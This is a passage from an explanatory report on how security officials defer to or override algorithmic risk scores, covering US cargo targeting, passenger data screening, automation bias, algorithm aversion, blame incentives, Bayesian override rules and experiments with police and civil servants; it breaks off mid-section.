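# Human Review of Algorithmic Risk Scores in Security Screening: Deference, Overrides and Their Errors

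## How a risk score reaches a human reviewer

In security screening, risk-scoring software helps officials decide which people, shipments or events to check. It assigns each case a risk score, a number or tier that ranks how likely the case is to be a threat. An official then decides whether to follow the score or override it. An override can be upward, treating the case as riskier than its score, or downward (a downgrade), treating it as less risky. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight the safeguard that every legal regime relies on, so it matters what officials do with the scores and how often they make mistakes.

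Customs agencies score cargo to choose which containers to scan or open. Border police screen airline passengers by comparing booking data with wanted lists and suspicious travel patterns. In immigration detention, software recommends whether officers should hold or release a person. Police forces rate reports of domestic violence to judge how much protection a victim needs. Intelligence agencies use software to pick out people, messages or events for an analyst to review.

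*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. For example, a customs officer who must clear each flagged container is in the loop, while the manager who decides how the software weighs a missing address is over the loop.

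### One shipment, from manifest to record

The process is easiest to follow in US maritime cargo, where U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) scores risk using software called the Automated Targeting System. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the steps in two reports, *Supply Chain Security* (2012) and *Supply Chain Security* (2015).

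A carrier must generally send CBP the ship's manifest 24 hours before loading at the foreign port, and the importer must supply ten further items, such as the country of origin. The software merges this information into one record per shipment and applies a set of weighted rules to it. One rule might check for a possible match between a company in the supply chain and a known terrorist, and another for a missing required address. The risk score is the total weight of the rules that detect their risk factors. In symbols, it is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, where each *w* is a rule's weight and each *x* is 1 if the rule detects its risk factor and 0 otherwise.

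CBP sorts the totals into low, medium and high risk. The lowest high-risk score is a threshold, meaning that a rule calls for action at or above it. Fewer than 1 percent of the roughly 11.6 million shipments that arrived each year from 2009 to 2013 reached it. According to GAO, the software automatically holds these shipments, though the *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) from DHS, CBP's parent department, describes automatic holds only "in some places".

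Officers whom CBP calls targeters must then review the data for every medium-risk and high-risk shipment. They can see which rules contributed to the score, read notes from colleagues at other ports, search the web, and look up a company's officers and assets in commercial databases. Targeters at all six targeting units that GAO visited for its 2012 report described the score as a starting point and said they based their decisions on this further research. For instance, a targeter may find that a shipper with a watchlisted name is not the company on the watchlist.

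An enforcement team then normally checks a high-risk shipment with radiation detectors and an X-ray or gamma-ray image. If the image shows an anomaly, the team has the container unloaded and searched by hand, and seizes any contraband. Some shipments instead receive a waiver, a recorded decision not to carry out this check. A shipment can receive one if it fits a category that CBP policy lists as an exception. It can also receive one if the targeter has a specific reason for thinking it safe and the port director or a deputy approves. The team logs each examination and its result in a module of the same software. The targeter logs waivers there too, choosing a reason from a menu and adding comments. These entries form the audit trail, the stored record of the score, the human decision, the reason for it and the time. GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) describes much the same sequence,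 in which a national targeting center in Virginia and targeters at the seaports both assess incoming cargo.

Other kinds of screening change parts of this sequence. CBP's software flags travelers whose details meet the conditions of a targeting rule, without giving them a score, and an officer reviews the match (Federal Register, 2010). EU law requires a human to review each automated passenger match individually, according to European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*. The EU's Court of Justice has added that states must give those reviewers clear and objective criteria, as *A Directive altered beyond recognition* notes. In Canada, software sorts visitor visa applications, but visa officers are not told the sorting rules or the software's analysis of a file, *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) reports, citing the government's impact assessment. The officers therefore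 have no score to accept or reject, though they may still guess at one from the way a file reaches them.

Scores are also calculated in different ways. With weighted rules, people choose the risk factors and set the weights; for its 2011 update, CBP consulted experts, including targeters from the ports, and compared five versions. A statistical model such as logistic regression also combines weighted factors, but a computer estimates the weights from past cases whose outcomes are known. In machine learning, the computer also finds the combinations of factors, often from far more variables and without producing a short formula. A reviewer can usually see what produced a rule-based score, because the software can list the rules that applied. A machine-learned score may come with a rough indication of which factors mattered, or with no explanation. Both statistical models and machine learning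 normally need examples of what they are meant to predict, and there are very few examples of terrorism. Even to test CBP's hand-set rules, its consultants had to use stand-ins, shipments with features they believed a real threat would share. In *Securing the Border*, a podcast, the senior CBP official Diane Sabatino mentions machine learning in the agency's targeting models. The EU court has ruled out self-learning systems for airline passenger data, as EU Reporter noted.

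### What a reviewer can do with a score

An official can accept, raise or lower a score, but can also change the result without openly disagreeing with the software. The table is modeled on US cargo screening.

| What the official does | Direction | Record it normally leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the score | None | The action taken, usually with no reason for agreeing |
| Raises it, by examining a low-risk or medium-risk shipment | Upward | The extra examination |
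| Lowers it, by clearing a medium-risk shipment after research | Downward | A review mark and perhaps a note |
| Waives a required examination | Downward | A waiver with its reason |
| Leaves the alert unanswered | Downward in effect | A gap |
| Changes the inputs so that the score moves | Either | A new score that looks like any other |

Upward overrides are routine. CBP expects targeters to pick some shipments for examination at their own discretion, and five of the six units in GAO's 2012 report reviewed every arriving shipment regardless of its score. A targeter who is concerned enough about a container still in a foreign port can ask the national center to order that it not be loaded. Overriding a medium score downward requires no waiver, because policy does not require an examination at that level. If research shows that the score came from a clerical error, the targeter can let the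 shipment pass.

Unanswered alerts are harder to study because they show up only as missing records. GAO labels high-risk shipments "not examined/not waived" when the file records neither an examination nor a waiver. Some of these shipments may have left the port with the alert still open, which CBP calls a "gate out" and requires ports to report. Others were examined by somebody who forgot to log it, and an auditor can't distinguish the two cases from the missing entry alone.

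Inputs often change for innocent reasons. Importers file customs entry documents later than the manifest, sometimes days after the ship has docked, and the software then recalculates the score. If the new documents confirm that the importer belongs to CBP's trusted-trader program, the score can drop below the threshold; other details can push it above. Neither change involves an override by an official. But where officials enter the inputs themselves, as with a police questionnaire, they can revise an answer until the software produces the tier they want. Unless the system keeps the earlier version, the file will show only the final score and the official's agreement with it.

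An agency can do this for many shipments at once by changing the rules, the weights or the threshold. GAO reported that CBP missed its target for scanning containers in fiscal year 2008 partly because an update to the rules had produced fewer mandatory examinations, and officers had not picked enough extra shipments to make up for it. A study that counted only individual overrides would miss such a change, because each affected shipment would appear as a lower score that an officer accepted.

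Records are least detailed when the official agrees with the score. An official who studied a file for an hour and one who clicked through it in four seconds can leave identical entries. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that agencies require officials to give a written reason whether they agree or disagree, and that agencies audit a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Even a good log may be of little use to outsiders, who may not be able to see it. The Canadian documents describe audit trails and override logging, but *Is This Not Enough?* found that the documents repeatedly class such material as not publicly available.

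### The four outcomes

Whatever route a case takes, it ends in one of four ways.

| | Officials act | Officials do not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | Threat caught | Threat missed |
| **No threat** | False alarm | Correct clearance |

Two terms from research on automation describe errors that people make because of the software. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, in severe cases even against contradictory evidence. It shows up as an omission error when a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert, and as a commission error when a person follows a wrong alert or recommendation. (People can also err the other way and reject advice that is better than their own judgment, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.)

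Omission errors belong in the "threat missed" cell and most commission errors in the "false alarm" cell, but each cell also contains other errors. If the software correctly flags a dangerous container and a targeter waives the examination, the missed threat is a mistaken downward override rather than an omission error, because the software did raise an alert. An officer who opens a harmless low-risk container on a hunch produces a false alarm without any prompting from the software. Detention tools recommend release as well as detention, so an officer who follows a wrong recommendation to release makes a commission error that belongs in the "threat missed" cell.

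### Why nearly every flag is a false alarm

In this invented example, a port receives 1,000,000 shipments in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous. The tool flags 5,000 shipments, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 8 | 2 |
| **Harmless** | 4,992 | 994,998 |

By most standards this is a very good tool. It catches 80 percent of the dangerous shipments (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags about 0.5 percent of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). A flagged shipment is roughly 800 times as likely to be dangerous as an unflagged one. And still only one flag in 625 is right. The share of correct flags equals the true positive rate times the share of all shipments that are dangerous, divided by the share that the tool flags:

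(0.8 × 0.00001) ÷ 0.005 = 0.0016, or 1 in 625

False alarms far outnumber the eight real finds because the base rate is so low. Harmless shipments outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. For half of its flags to be correct while it still caught eight dangerous shipments, the tool could raise only eight false alarms in the whole year.

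If 50 reviewers split the flags evenly, each would review 100 a year. At most eight reviewers would see a dangerous shipment, so at least 42 would see only false alarms all year. A reviewer who concluded that the tool was useless would be wrong, but nothing in their own cases would show it. Someone who waived every flag without reading it would be right 624 times out of 625.

Suppose the reviewers waive 500 of the 5,000 flags at random. They avoid a tenth of the examinations and should expect to miss a tenth of the dangerous shipments they would have caught, or 0.8 shipments. There is about a 43 percent chance that they miss none. Reviewers hope to do better than chance by waiving the flags that their research explains, and a waiver policy is worthwhile if it misses clearly fewer than 0.8 dangerous shipments on average. But nobody opens the waived containers, so nobody knows how many dangerous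 shipments were missed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome is visible for only some of the decisions. Random upward overrides would achieve almost nothing, because opening 500 unflagged shipments at random would find only 0.001 dangerous ones on average.

Correct flags have been even rarer in actual cargo screening than in the hypothetical port. GAO reported that, as of 2012, no one had found a true security threat in a cargo container. Targeters had therefore never seen the national security rules correctly flag one.

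Reviewers in passenger screening find more correct matches, mainly because a correct match there establishes less. In 2025 German authorities processed data on about 176.9 million passengers, counting frequent flyers more than once. *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), the German federal government's answer to a parliamentary question, lists 242,427 cases from database matches and 4,615 from matches against suspicious patterns. Staff at the Federal Criminal Police Office's passenger data unit reviewed all of them and passed on 100,406, about 41 percent. The European Commission has reported a larger share of false matches. Its impact assessment found that the automated analysis wrongly identified five out of every six people it flagged, a finding the EU court cited, according to the campaign group EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says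 EU’s highest court*.

A confirmed match in Germany means only that staff judged the passenger data to fit a police listing or a pattern, not that they found a terrorist. More than 76,000 of the notices they passed on concerned searches for objects, such as stolen passports. The unit's staff rejected nearly 147,000 matches. Many of these probably had mundane causes, such as similar spellings of names or missing dates of birth, which *Passenger data at German police* (2021) lists among the usual sources of error. The government's figures do not show how many genuine matches staff rejected by mistake.

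## Why reviewers defer to scores and why they reject them

The German staff who rejected nearly 147,000 passenger matches may have checked each one and found a different person with a similar name, or they may have seen so many useless matches that they stopped looking closely. The totals are consistent with both. Psychologists, economists and scholars of public administration have proposed several explanations of how people respond to automated advice. These lead to different predictions about which scores reviewers will reject and whether they will judge the risk to be higher or lower than the score indicates.

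### Automation bias and complacency

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where Kathleen Mosier and colleagues introduced the term after a study in which pilots made both omission and commission errors during a simulated flight. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes how Linda Skitka and colleagues then found the same errors among students doing similar monitoring tasks. The experimenters told the students that the automated aid could fail and that the other instruments never did. Many students still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. Students gave more correct responses with a reliable aid, but those whose aid was sometimes wrong made more errors than students who had no aid.

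The usual explanation for deference is that people treat the software's answer as a substitute for looking. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, draw two reasons for this from earlier research. People assume that automated systems are better than they are, and they avoid demanding mental work. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on this habit and on complacency, a closely related idea about attention. They found that complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

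These theories predict that reviewers will agree with risk scores too often, whether the scores are too low or too high. Reviewers would clear dangerous cases that have low scores and act on harmless cases that have high ones, and they would make both errors more often when busy. Other reviewers who judged the same wrongly scored files without seeing the scores should make fewer mistakes.

Alberdi and colleagues think that calling operators complacent blames them too quickly. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, leaving radiologists to decide which patients to recall for more tests. With the software, some radiologists made fewer errors on some cases, while others made more, including some who said they mistrusted it. A radiologist might search less thoroughly, or might drop a planned recall because no mark appeared, although the designers never meant a missing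 mark to count as evidence of health. Radiologists might also demand stronger signs of cancer before recalling a patient whose X-ray had no marks. False marks take time to check, which leaves less time for the rest of the image, so even a radiologist who doesn't trust the software at all can miss a cancer because of it.

Some reliance is also deliberate. Wickens and Dixon, psychologists cited by Alberdi and colleagues, argue that operators often know a tool is imperfect and rely on it to save effort for other work. A cargo targeter who skims low-scoring files in a busy week may be using the time well. Whether this counts as bias depends on how many threats the skimmed files contain and what the targeter does with the time saved.

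Alberdi and colleagues also use Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance, which means acting because the system gave a warning, and reliance, which means doing nothing because it gave none. The same person can show much of one and little of the other. For example, an officer might clear every traveler scored as low-risk without reading the record, yet dispute the system's judgment whenever it gives an alert.

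### Losing confidence after an error

Some experiments have found the opposite tendency. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people could tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical model or of a human. In the basic version, participants played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real past students had done. Some first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true result each time, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus for the next ten students.

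The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' results, against 0.16 for the participants' own predictions. Yet people who had watched the model work were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of those who had made predictions alongside the model, 83 percent had seen it do better overall, and even they were less likely to bet on it. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked US states by airline passengers, a task on which human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

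Confidence ratings suggest why. In all four studies that tested this, people lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes. In only one of those studies did they lose confidence in the human forecaster after seeing human mistakes, even though those mistakes were larger. Most people who were equally confident in both still chose the human.

A reviewer who reacts in this way should reject low scores as well as high ones, and should do so more after learning of the tool's mistakes. It is hard to generalize from these experiments to a security agency, though. The participants were lab volunteers and online workers. They chose between the model and a human before seeing the model's predictions for the cases that counted, so none of them overrode a particular score, up or down. They also learned the true answer after every practice prediction, whereas a targeter who waives an examination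 normally never finds out what was in the container.

### The effect of false alarms

Targeters do learn the result when they open a container, and the contents are almost always harmless. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* uses "misuse" to mean relying on automation too much and "disuse" to mean neglecting it, as when operators ignore warnings. Frequent false alarms are an obvious cause of disuse. At the hypothetical port, where 624 flags in 625 are wrong, a reviewer may go a whole career without seeing a flag that was worth taking seriously.

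The false-alarm explanation is narrower than algorithm aversion. It predicts that reviewers will downgrade high scores but predicts little about low ones, since experience keeps confirming that low-scoring cases are harmless. It also predicts that reviewers will downgrade more often as their run of false alarms gets longer, and less often after a real find, even if the tool's accuracy has not changed. An agency can try to prevent this with rules. Alberdi and colleagues note that pilots have strict instructions to treat every message from their collision avoidance system as genuine. CBP's requirement that a manager approve certain waivers works similarly, by making an alert harder to dismiss than to act on.

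False alarms can also harm decisions by using up time, even if they don't change anyone's opinion of the software. An office with too many flags may leave some unanswered, or hurry through all of them and miss a correct one. An auditor would see downgrades in both cases, and would be wrong to conclude that the staff distrusted the tool.

### Professional judgment and prior beliefs

Some officials object to using a formula to judge individuals. In the 1940s, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of reoffending. An officer who has interviewed someone may similarly doubt that a score built from other people's histories applies to that person.

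Control over one's own work also matters. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency first among the reasons people reject algorithms. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's judgment than over their own, though this compares two separate experiments. Their follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. Getting staff to use a tool at all may therefore require accepting some small overrides.

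Staff who cannot openly refuse a tool may work around it. Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin observed a large urban police department and a criminal court, and found strong professional resistance to predictive software. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), they also found that discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the organization instead of disappearing. This suggests that formal overrides would be rare, and edited inputs and unanswered alerts more common. How staff treat a tool also depends greatly on their employer. Kahn and colleagues contrast the US Army, whose procedures for the Patriot missile system favored the machine's judgment, with the US Navy, whose procedures for the comparable AEGIS system favored the human operator's.

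Reviewers may also treat the same score differently depending on whom it describes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for following advice when it fits one's beliefs and discounting it when it does not. They base the idea on research showing that public officials give more weight to information that confirms their beliefs, and they apply it to stereotypes. An official who thinks a minority group is dangerous would accept high scores for its members and raise low ones, but would more readily lower high scores for everyone else. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also suspected that software could make this bias worse than human advice does, because officials can use a seemingly neutral number as an excuse.

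Selective adherence could leave the overall agreement rate looking ordinary, since extra acceptances for one group would offset extra rejections for another. To detect it, an investigator would have to compare people from different groups who have similar scores. Lee and colleagues describe one such comparison, the economist Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there overrode the recommended default to set harsher bond conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. The gap is consistent with selective adherence, but it does not show which individual overrides were mistakes.

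### Blame

An official can expect an inquiry if someone they release commits an attack. If they detain a harmless person, usually nobody can prove the mistake, because the detainee never had the chance to show that release would have been safe. This is the selective labels problem, and it makes officials less likely to be blamed for detaining too many people than for releasing too many.

A little arithmetic shows what this does to decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker, such as a judge, who must choose between a safe action (holding a defendant) and a risky one (releasing the defendant). Let *h* be the cost of a needless hold, *r* the cost of a bad release, and *p* the probability that this person would do harm. Releasing has an expected cost of *p* × *r*, and holding has an expected cost of (1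 − *p*) × *h*. The two are equal when

*p* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *r*)

This is the threshold. Above it, holding is the cheaper choice. Suppose an agency considers a bad release nine times as costly as a needless hold, but its officials also count costs to themselves:

| Whose costs | Needless hold | Bad release | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| An official who fears blame for a bad release | 1 | 19 | 5% |
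| An official whose own unit pays for each hold | 3 | 9 | 25% |

The agency would release a person with a 7 percent risk, which is below its threshold. The official who fears blame would hold this person, which is an upward override. The official whose unit pays for holding people would release a person with a 20 percent risk, even though that is above the threshold, which is a downgrade. Both officials may believe the score completely. They disagree with the agency, and with each other, only about how bad each error is.

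Holding a case can burden an agency. A port that examines a container needs staff, scanner time and yard space, and may have to deal with an importer whose goods are late. A detention office may have no free beds. So the same theory predicts upward overrides in one agency and downgrades in another, or a change of direction within one agency when its beds run out.

McLaughlin and Spiess treat another kind of blame as the main one. In their model, officials face an extra penalty only for mistakes that go against the software's recommendation. The penalty might come from an audit triggered by the deviation, or it might be psychological, because people tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain and may measure their results against what the software recommended. If the software recommends holding and the penalty for a bad release is 10, the agency's threshold of 10 percent falls to 1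 ÷ (1 + 9 + 10), or 5 percent. If it recommends release and the penalty for a needless hold is 2, the threshold rises to 3 ÷ (3 + 9), or 25 percent. Either way, fear of contradicting the software makes the official more likely to agree with it, whereas fear of any bad release produces upward overrides, including overrides of recommendations to release.

Some evidence suggests that officials think about blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, report another of Albright's findings from Kentucky: in marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient bail decision about 50 percent more likely. Albright's explanation is that judges expect less of the blame for a release that goes wrong if the recommendation was lenient. Ozer and colleagues also mention a school therapist who told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to override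 an AI system's warning that a student might be suicidal, because he could be liable.

Ozer and colleagues' own experiments did not find that the public assigns blame in this way. Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions an algorithm had recommended probation, and in others prison. Respondents blamed the judge slightly more in both cases than a judge who decided alone, by about 9 percent when the judge had followed the algorithm and 6 percent when the judge had gone against it. A further experiment with a new sample found no significant difference.

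The result is evidence against the idea that software shields an official from public anger. It is weaker evidence about what officials fear, since they may worry more about a supervisor or a lawsuit than about public opinion. The judge released the driver in every version, so the experiments could not compare blame for a bad release with blame for a needless detention, and the prediction of upward overrides depends on that comparison.

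Fear of blame therefore remains a hypothesis, but researchers can test it against override records. If it is right, most overrides should be upward where a bad release makes the news and the burden of detention falls on someone else, and downward where acting burdens the reviewer's own unit and a missed threat is unlikely to come to light.

### The broken leg

Reviewers also sometimes reject a score because they know something that the software doesn't take into account. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone sensible who then learns that the professor has just broken a leg would reject the prediction. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data.

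In security screening, a "broken leg", meaning a decisive fact that the score doesn't account for, might be a fingerprint check proving that a traveler is not the wanted person with the same name. Such a fact can also justify treating a case as riskier than its score suggests. For example, a low-scoring container becomes a high priority if a reliable informant says that it holds explosives.

Meehl's book reviewed 20 studies that compared formulas with human experts and, by Dietvorst and colleagues' summary, concluded that the formulas did better. Dietvorst and colleagues also cite a later analysis of 136 studies in which formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. These comparisons do not measure how well a person could correct a formula. Still, if experts often had decisive private knowledge, they should have done better than they did.

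The broken leg example is convincing because the fact is certain, missing from the formula, and almost decisive. Much of what reviewers notice has none of these properties. A traveler's nervousness, for example, is a matter of opinion and is common among harmless people. An officer who finds a decisive exception in every third file is probably giving ordinary details too much weight.

### When an override is justified

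Probability theory gives a rule for weighing facts that are less decisive than a broken leg. It is easiest to state in odds. A risk of 20 percent means one threat for every four harmless cases, or odds of 1:4. The reviewer's new evidence has a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing that evidence if the case is a threat, divided by the probability of seeing it if the case is harmless. A ratio below 1 points toward harmless, and a ratio above 1 points toward a threat. The rule is

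odds from the score × likelihood ratio = updated odds

An override is justified if the score and the updated odds are on opposite sides of the threshold, downward if the updated odds are below it and upward if they are above it.

Suppose the software gives a container a 20 percent chance of holding smuggled goods, and the agency examines anything above 10 percent, which is odds of 1:9. For a downgrade, the reviewer needs

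1/4 × likelihood ratio < 1/9

so the ratio has to be below 4/9, or about 0.44. The evidence must be less than half as likely to turn up for a smuggler as for an honest importer.

Suppose the targeter phones the buyer named in the documents, who describes the order correctly. If 90 percent of honest shipments and 30 percent of smugglers' shipments would pass this test, the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third. The updated odds are 1:12, a risk of about 8 percent, and the targeter is justified in clearing the container. But if smugglers are better prepared and half of their shipments would pass, the ratio is about 0.56. The call still lowers the risk, but only to about 12 percent, so the team should examine the container.

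The rule works only if the evidence is new. Suppose the targeter's reason for a downgrade is the importer's clean record over five years, which the software has already counted. Without that record, the odds would have been 3:4, and the software multiplied them by the record's ratio of one third to get 1:4. If the targeter multiplies by one third again, the result is 1:12, which seems low enough to skip the examination, but the risk is still 20 percent, twice the threshold.

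Double counting can also produce needless examinations. The software might triple a shipment's odds because its address is missing, giving it a score of 5 percent, or odds of 1:19. A targeter who notices the missing address and triples the odds again gets 3:19, or about 14 percent, and orders an examination that the evidence does not support. The mistake is easy to make because the reviewer is also likely to notice a fact important enough to affect the score.

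Partial overlap causes a milder version of this error. A business partner's letter vouching for the importer may not be among the software's inputs, but if importers with clean records usually have such letters, it adds little to what the score already reflects. The ratio should measure only the information about this importer that the letter adds to the score. A reviewer who gets a machine-learned score without an explanation has to guess at the overlap.

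The rule also requires the score to be a probability. CBP's totals of rule weights are not probabilities, and neither are labels such as "high risk". To convert them into odds, an agency has to know how often cases with a given score proved to be threats, and it cannot learn this from cases that nobody checked. If a tool is known to exaggerate the risk for some group, a reviewer is right to start from lower odds for members of that group, even without new facts about the individual.

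Finally, the official has to use the agency's threshold. Odds of 1:9, or 10 percent, mean treating a bad release as nine times as bad as a needless hold, as in the table above. An official who uses a threshold of their own, such as 5 percent or 25 percent, can apply the rule perfectly and still make overrides that the agency would reject.

### Why agreement rates are hard to interpret

Agencies often report how frequently their staff agree with the software, but a high rate is not reliable evidence of automation bias, nor a low rate of algorithm aversion.

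The agreement rate depends heavily on how many cases are easy. At the hypothetical port, the software flags 5,000 of the 1,000,000 shipments. Reviewers who cleared every shipment, flagged or not, would agree with the software 99.5 percent of the time but miss every dangerous shipment it had found. A useful report would give separate rates for high and low scores.

Following a score can also be the right decision, if the score is accurate and the reviewer has no new evidence with a strong enough likelihood ratio to outweigh it. For a tool with good information, this could be true of nearly every file. Reviewers can agree with a score without being influenced by it, because they have read the same documents it was based on.

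Lee and colleagues tested directly whether scores influence decisions in college admissions. A selective US university had two models that were about equally accurate overall but put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. Showing the more favorable score made almost no difference to an applicant's chance of admission. Strong applicants would tend to get both high scores and offers even if no one looked at the scores, so counting how often officers agreed with the scores would not have shown whether the scores influenced them. The university used its scores as a rough guide with no threshold, so officers using a system that recommends detention might well respond differently. College admissions also has no single correct answer, so the experiment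 could not test whether any decision was right.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous. An override is evidence of algorithm aversion only if the rejected advice was better than the alternative. The European Commission found that automated analysis of passenger data wrongly identified five out of every six people it flagged. Staff who rejected five in six matches could be making no errors, or they could be rejecting correct matches and accepting false ones. Other overrides follow from policy, such as CBP's standing exceptions for certain categories of cargo.

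Reviewers need to override the scores that are wrong, and studies differ on how well they do this. Lee and colleagues cite research on a child welfare hotline by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which staff were less likely to follow a displayed score when it misstated the risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. They also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people overseeing an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. An office's override rate alone does not show which group its reviewers resemble. To find out, a researcher needs known outcomes, or an experiment that shows reviewers some wrong scores and compares their decisions with those of reviewers who saw no score.

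## Experiments with police officers and other public officials

Few experiments on working officials can show whether an override was correct. Most measure how much officials trust algorithmic advice or how far they shift their judgments toward it. The experiments that can show whether overrides were correct have mostly used members of the public.

### Advice that fits an officer's expectations

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested whether police officers defer to software or to their own experience. In 2021, contacts in four local Dutch police departments sent an online survey to about 400 street-level officers. The survey had three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing), and 124 officers completed at least one. In each scenario, the suspects had just fled, and the officer had to help seal off the area by going to one of two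 locations. A mock system, modeled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted escape routes and recommended a location.

The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location they would expect to be right. Cash machine robbers, the officers said, almost always escape by highway in a fast car. A recommendation to wait near the highway was therefore congruent with professional judgment, and a recommendation of the other location was incongruent. Each officer received one or the other at random, with or without a one-sentence reason, and then rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7. The 294 completed scenarios gave these averages:

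| Trust in the advice (1 to 7) | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Incongruent** | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| **Congruent** | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice that matched their own judgment about 0.38 points more than advice that did not (*p* = 0.003). Explanations made no statistically significant difference. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are more prone to confirmation bias (favoring information that supports what they already think) than to automation bias.

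They also conclude that officers follow congruent advice, but their evidence is indirect. Officers were more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more, with each extra point of trust raising the odds by about 28 percent. The paper does not report how often officers followed congruent and incongruent advice separately. Putting the average trust levels into its regression formula gives estimates of 57 percent for incongruent recommendations and 59 percent for congruent ones. The true gap could be larger, because congruence might change an officer's choice without changing the trust rating.

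The same formula implies that officers followed about 170 of the 294 recommendations. Only 132 were congruent, so officers must have followed at least 38 or so of the 162 incongruent ones. Some may have deferred to the software, and others may have disagreed with their colleagues about where suspects go. Another group of officers chose a location without a recommendation, and their choices could have helped to distinguish these explanations. The researchers left that group out of the analysis because it did not test any of their preregistered hypotheses.

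The officers were choosing a place rather than rating a person, so their overrides did not raise or lower a risk rating. The incidents were invented, and the incongruent advice was unexpected but not wrong, so it is impossible to tell whether an officer who rejected it made a mistake.

### Software compared with human advisers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people give more authority to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants played members of a Dutch school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance, supposedly with 95 percent accuracy. Some participants read that a machine learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so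 participants had to decide which evidence to believe.

| Share who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Among citizens, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants, who came from ministries, local government, the police and defense, followed the algorithm significantly less than they followed the consultants. A month earlier, the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used a self-learning algorithm that included nationality as an input to select families for fraud checks. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap shrank to 6.9 against 8.8 percent and was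 no longer significant. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore see the result as a reaction to the scandal rather than lasting distrust of software.

Roughly nine in ten participants overrode the low score. For the teacher who had it, this was a downward override, since they treated her as a smaller risk than her score suggested. But the board had to dismiss somebody, so everyone who spared her dismissed a colleague with a 6 or an 8, which was an upward override. The experiment therefore can't show whether people generally lean toward upward or downward overrides. It is good evidence that calling a score algorithmic gives it no extra authority, but because no group saw only the written evaluations, it doesn't show how much influence the score itself has. And since the teachers were fictional, no one knows which choice was right.

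American professionals seem more willing to use software. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,019 people in late 2022. About 29 percent had worked in law enforcement, 31 percent as paralegals and 42 percent as lawyers or law students, with some overlap, and only 3 percent had been judges.

In an experiment on reoffending, respondents read eight profiles based on real defendants in Broward County, Florida, and estimated the chance that each would commit another felony within two years. They then saw an estimate from an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of 286 people like themselves, and could revise their own. The advice was the same number whatever its source. Kennedy and colleagues measured how far people moved:

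weight of advice = distance moved ÷ distance between first estimate and advice

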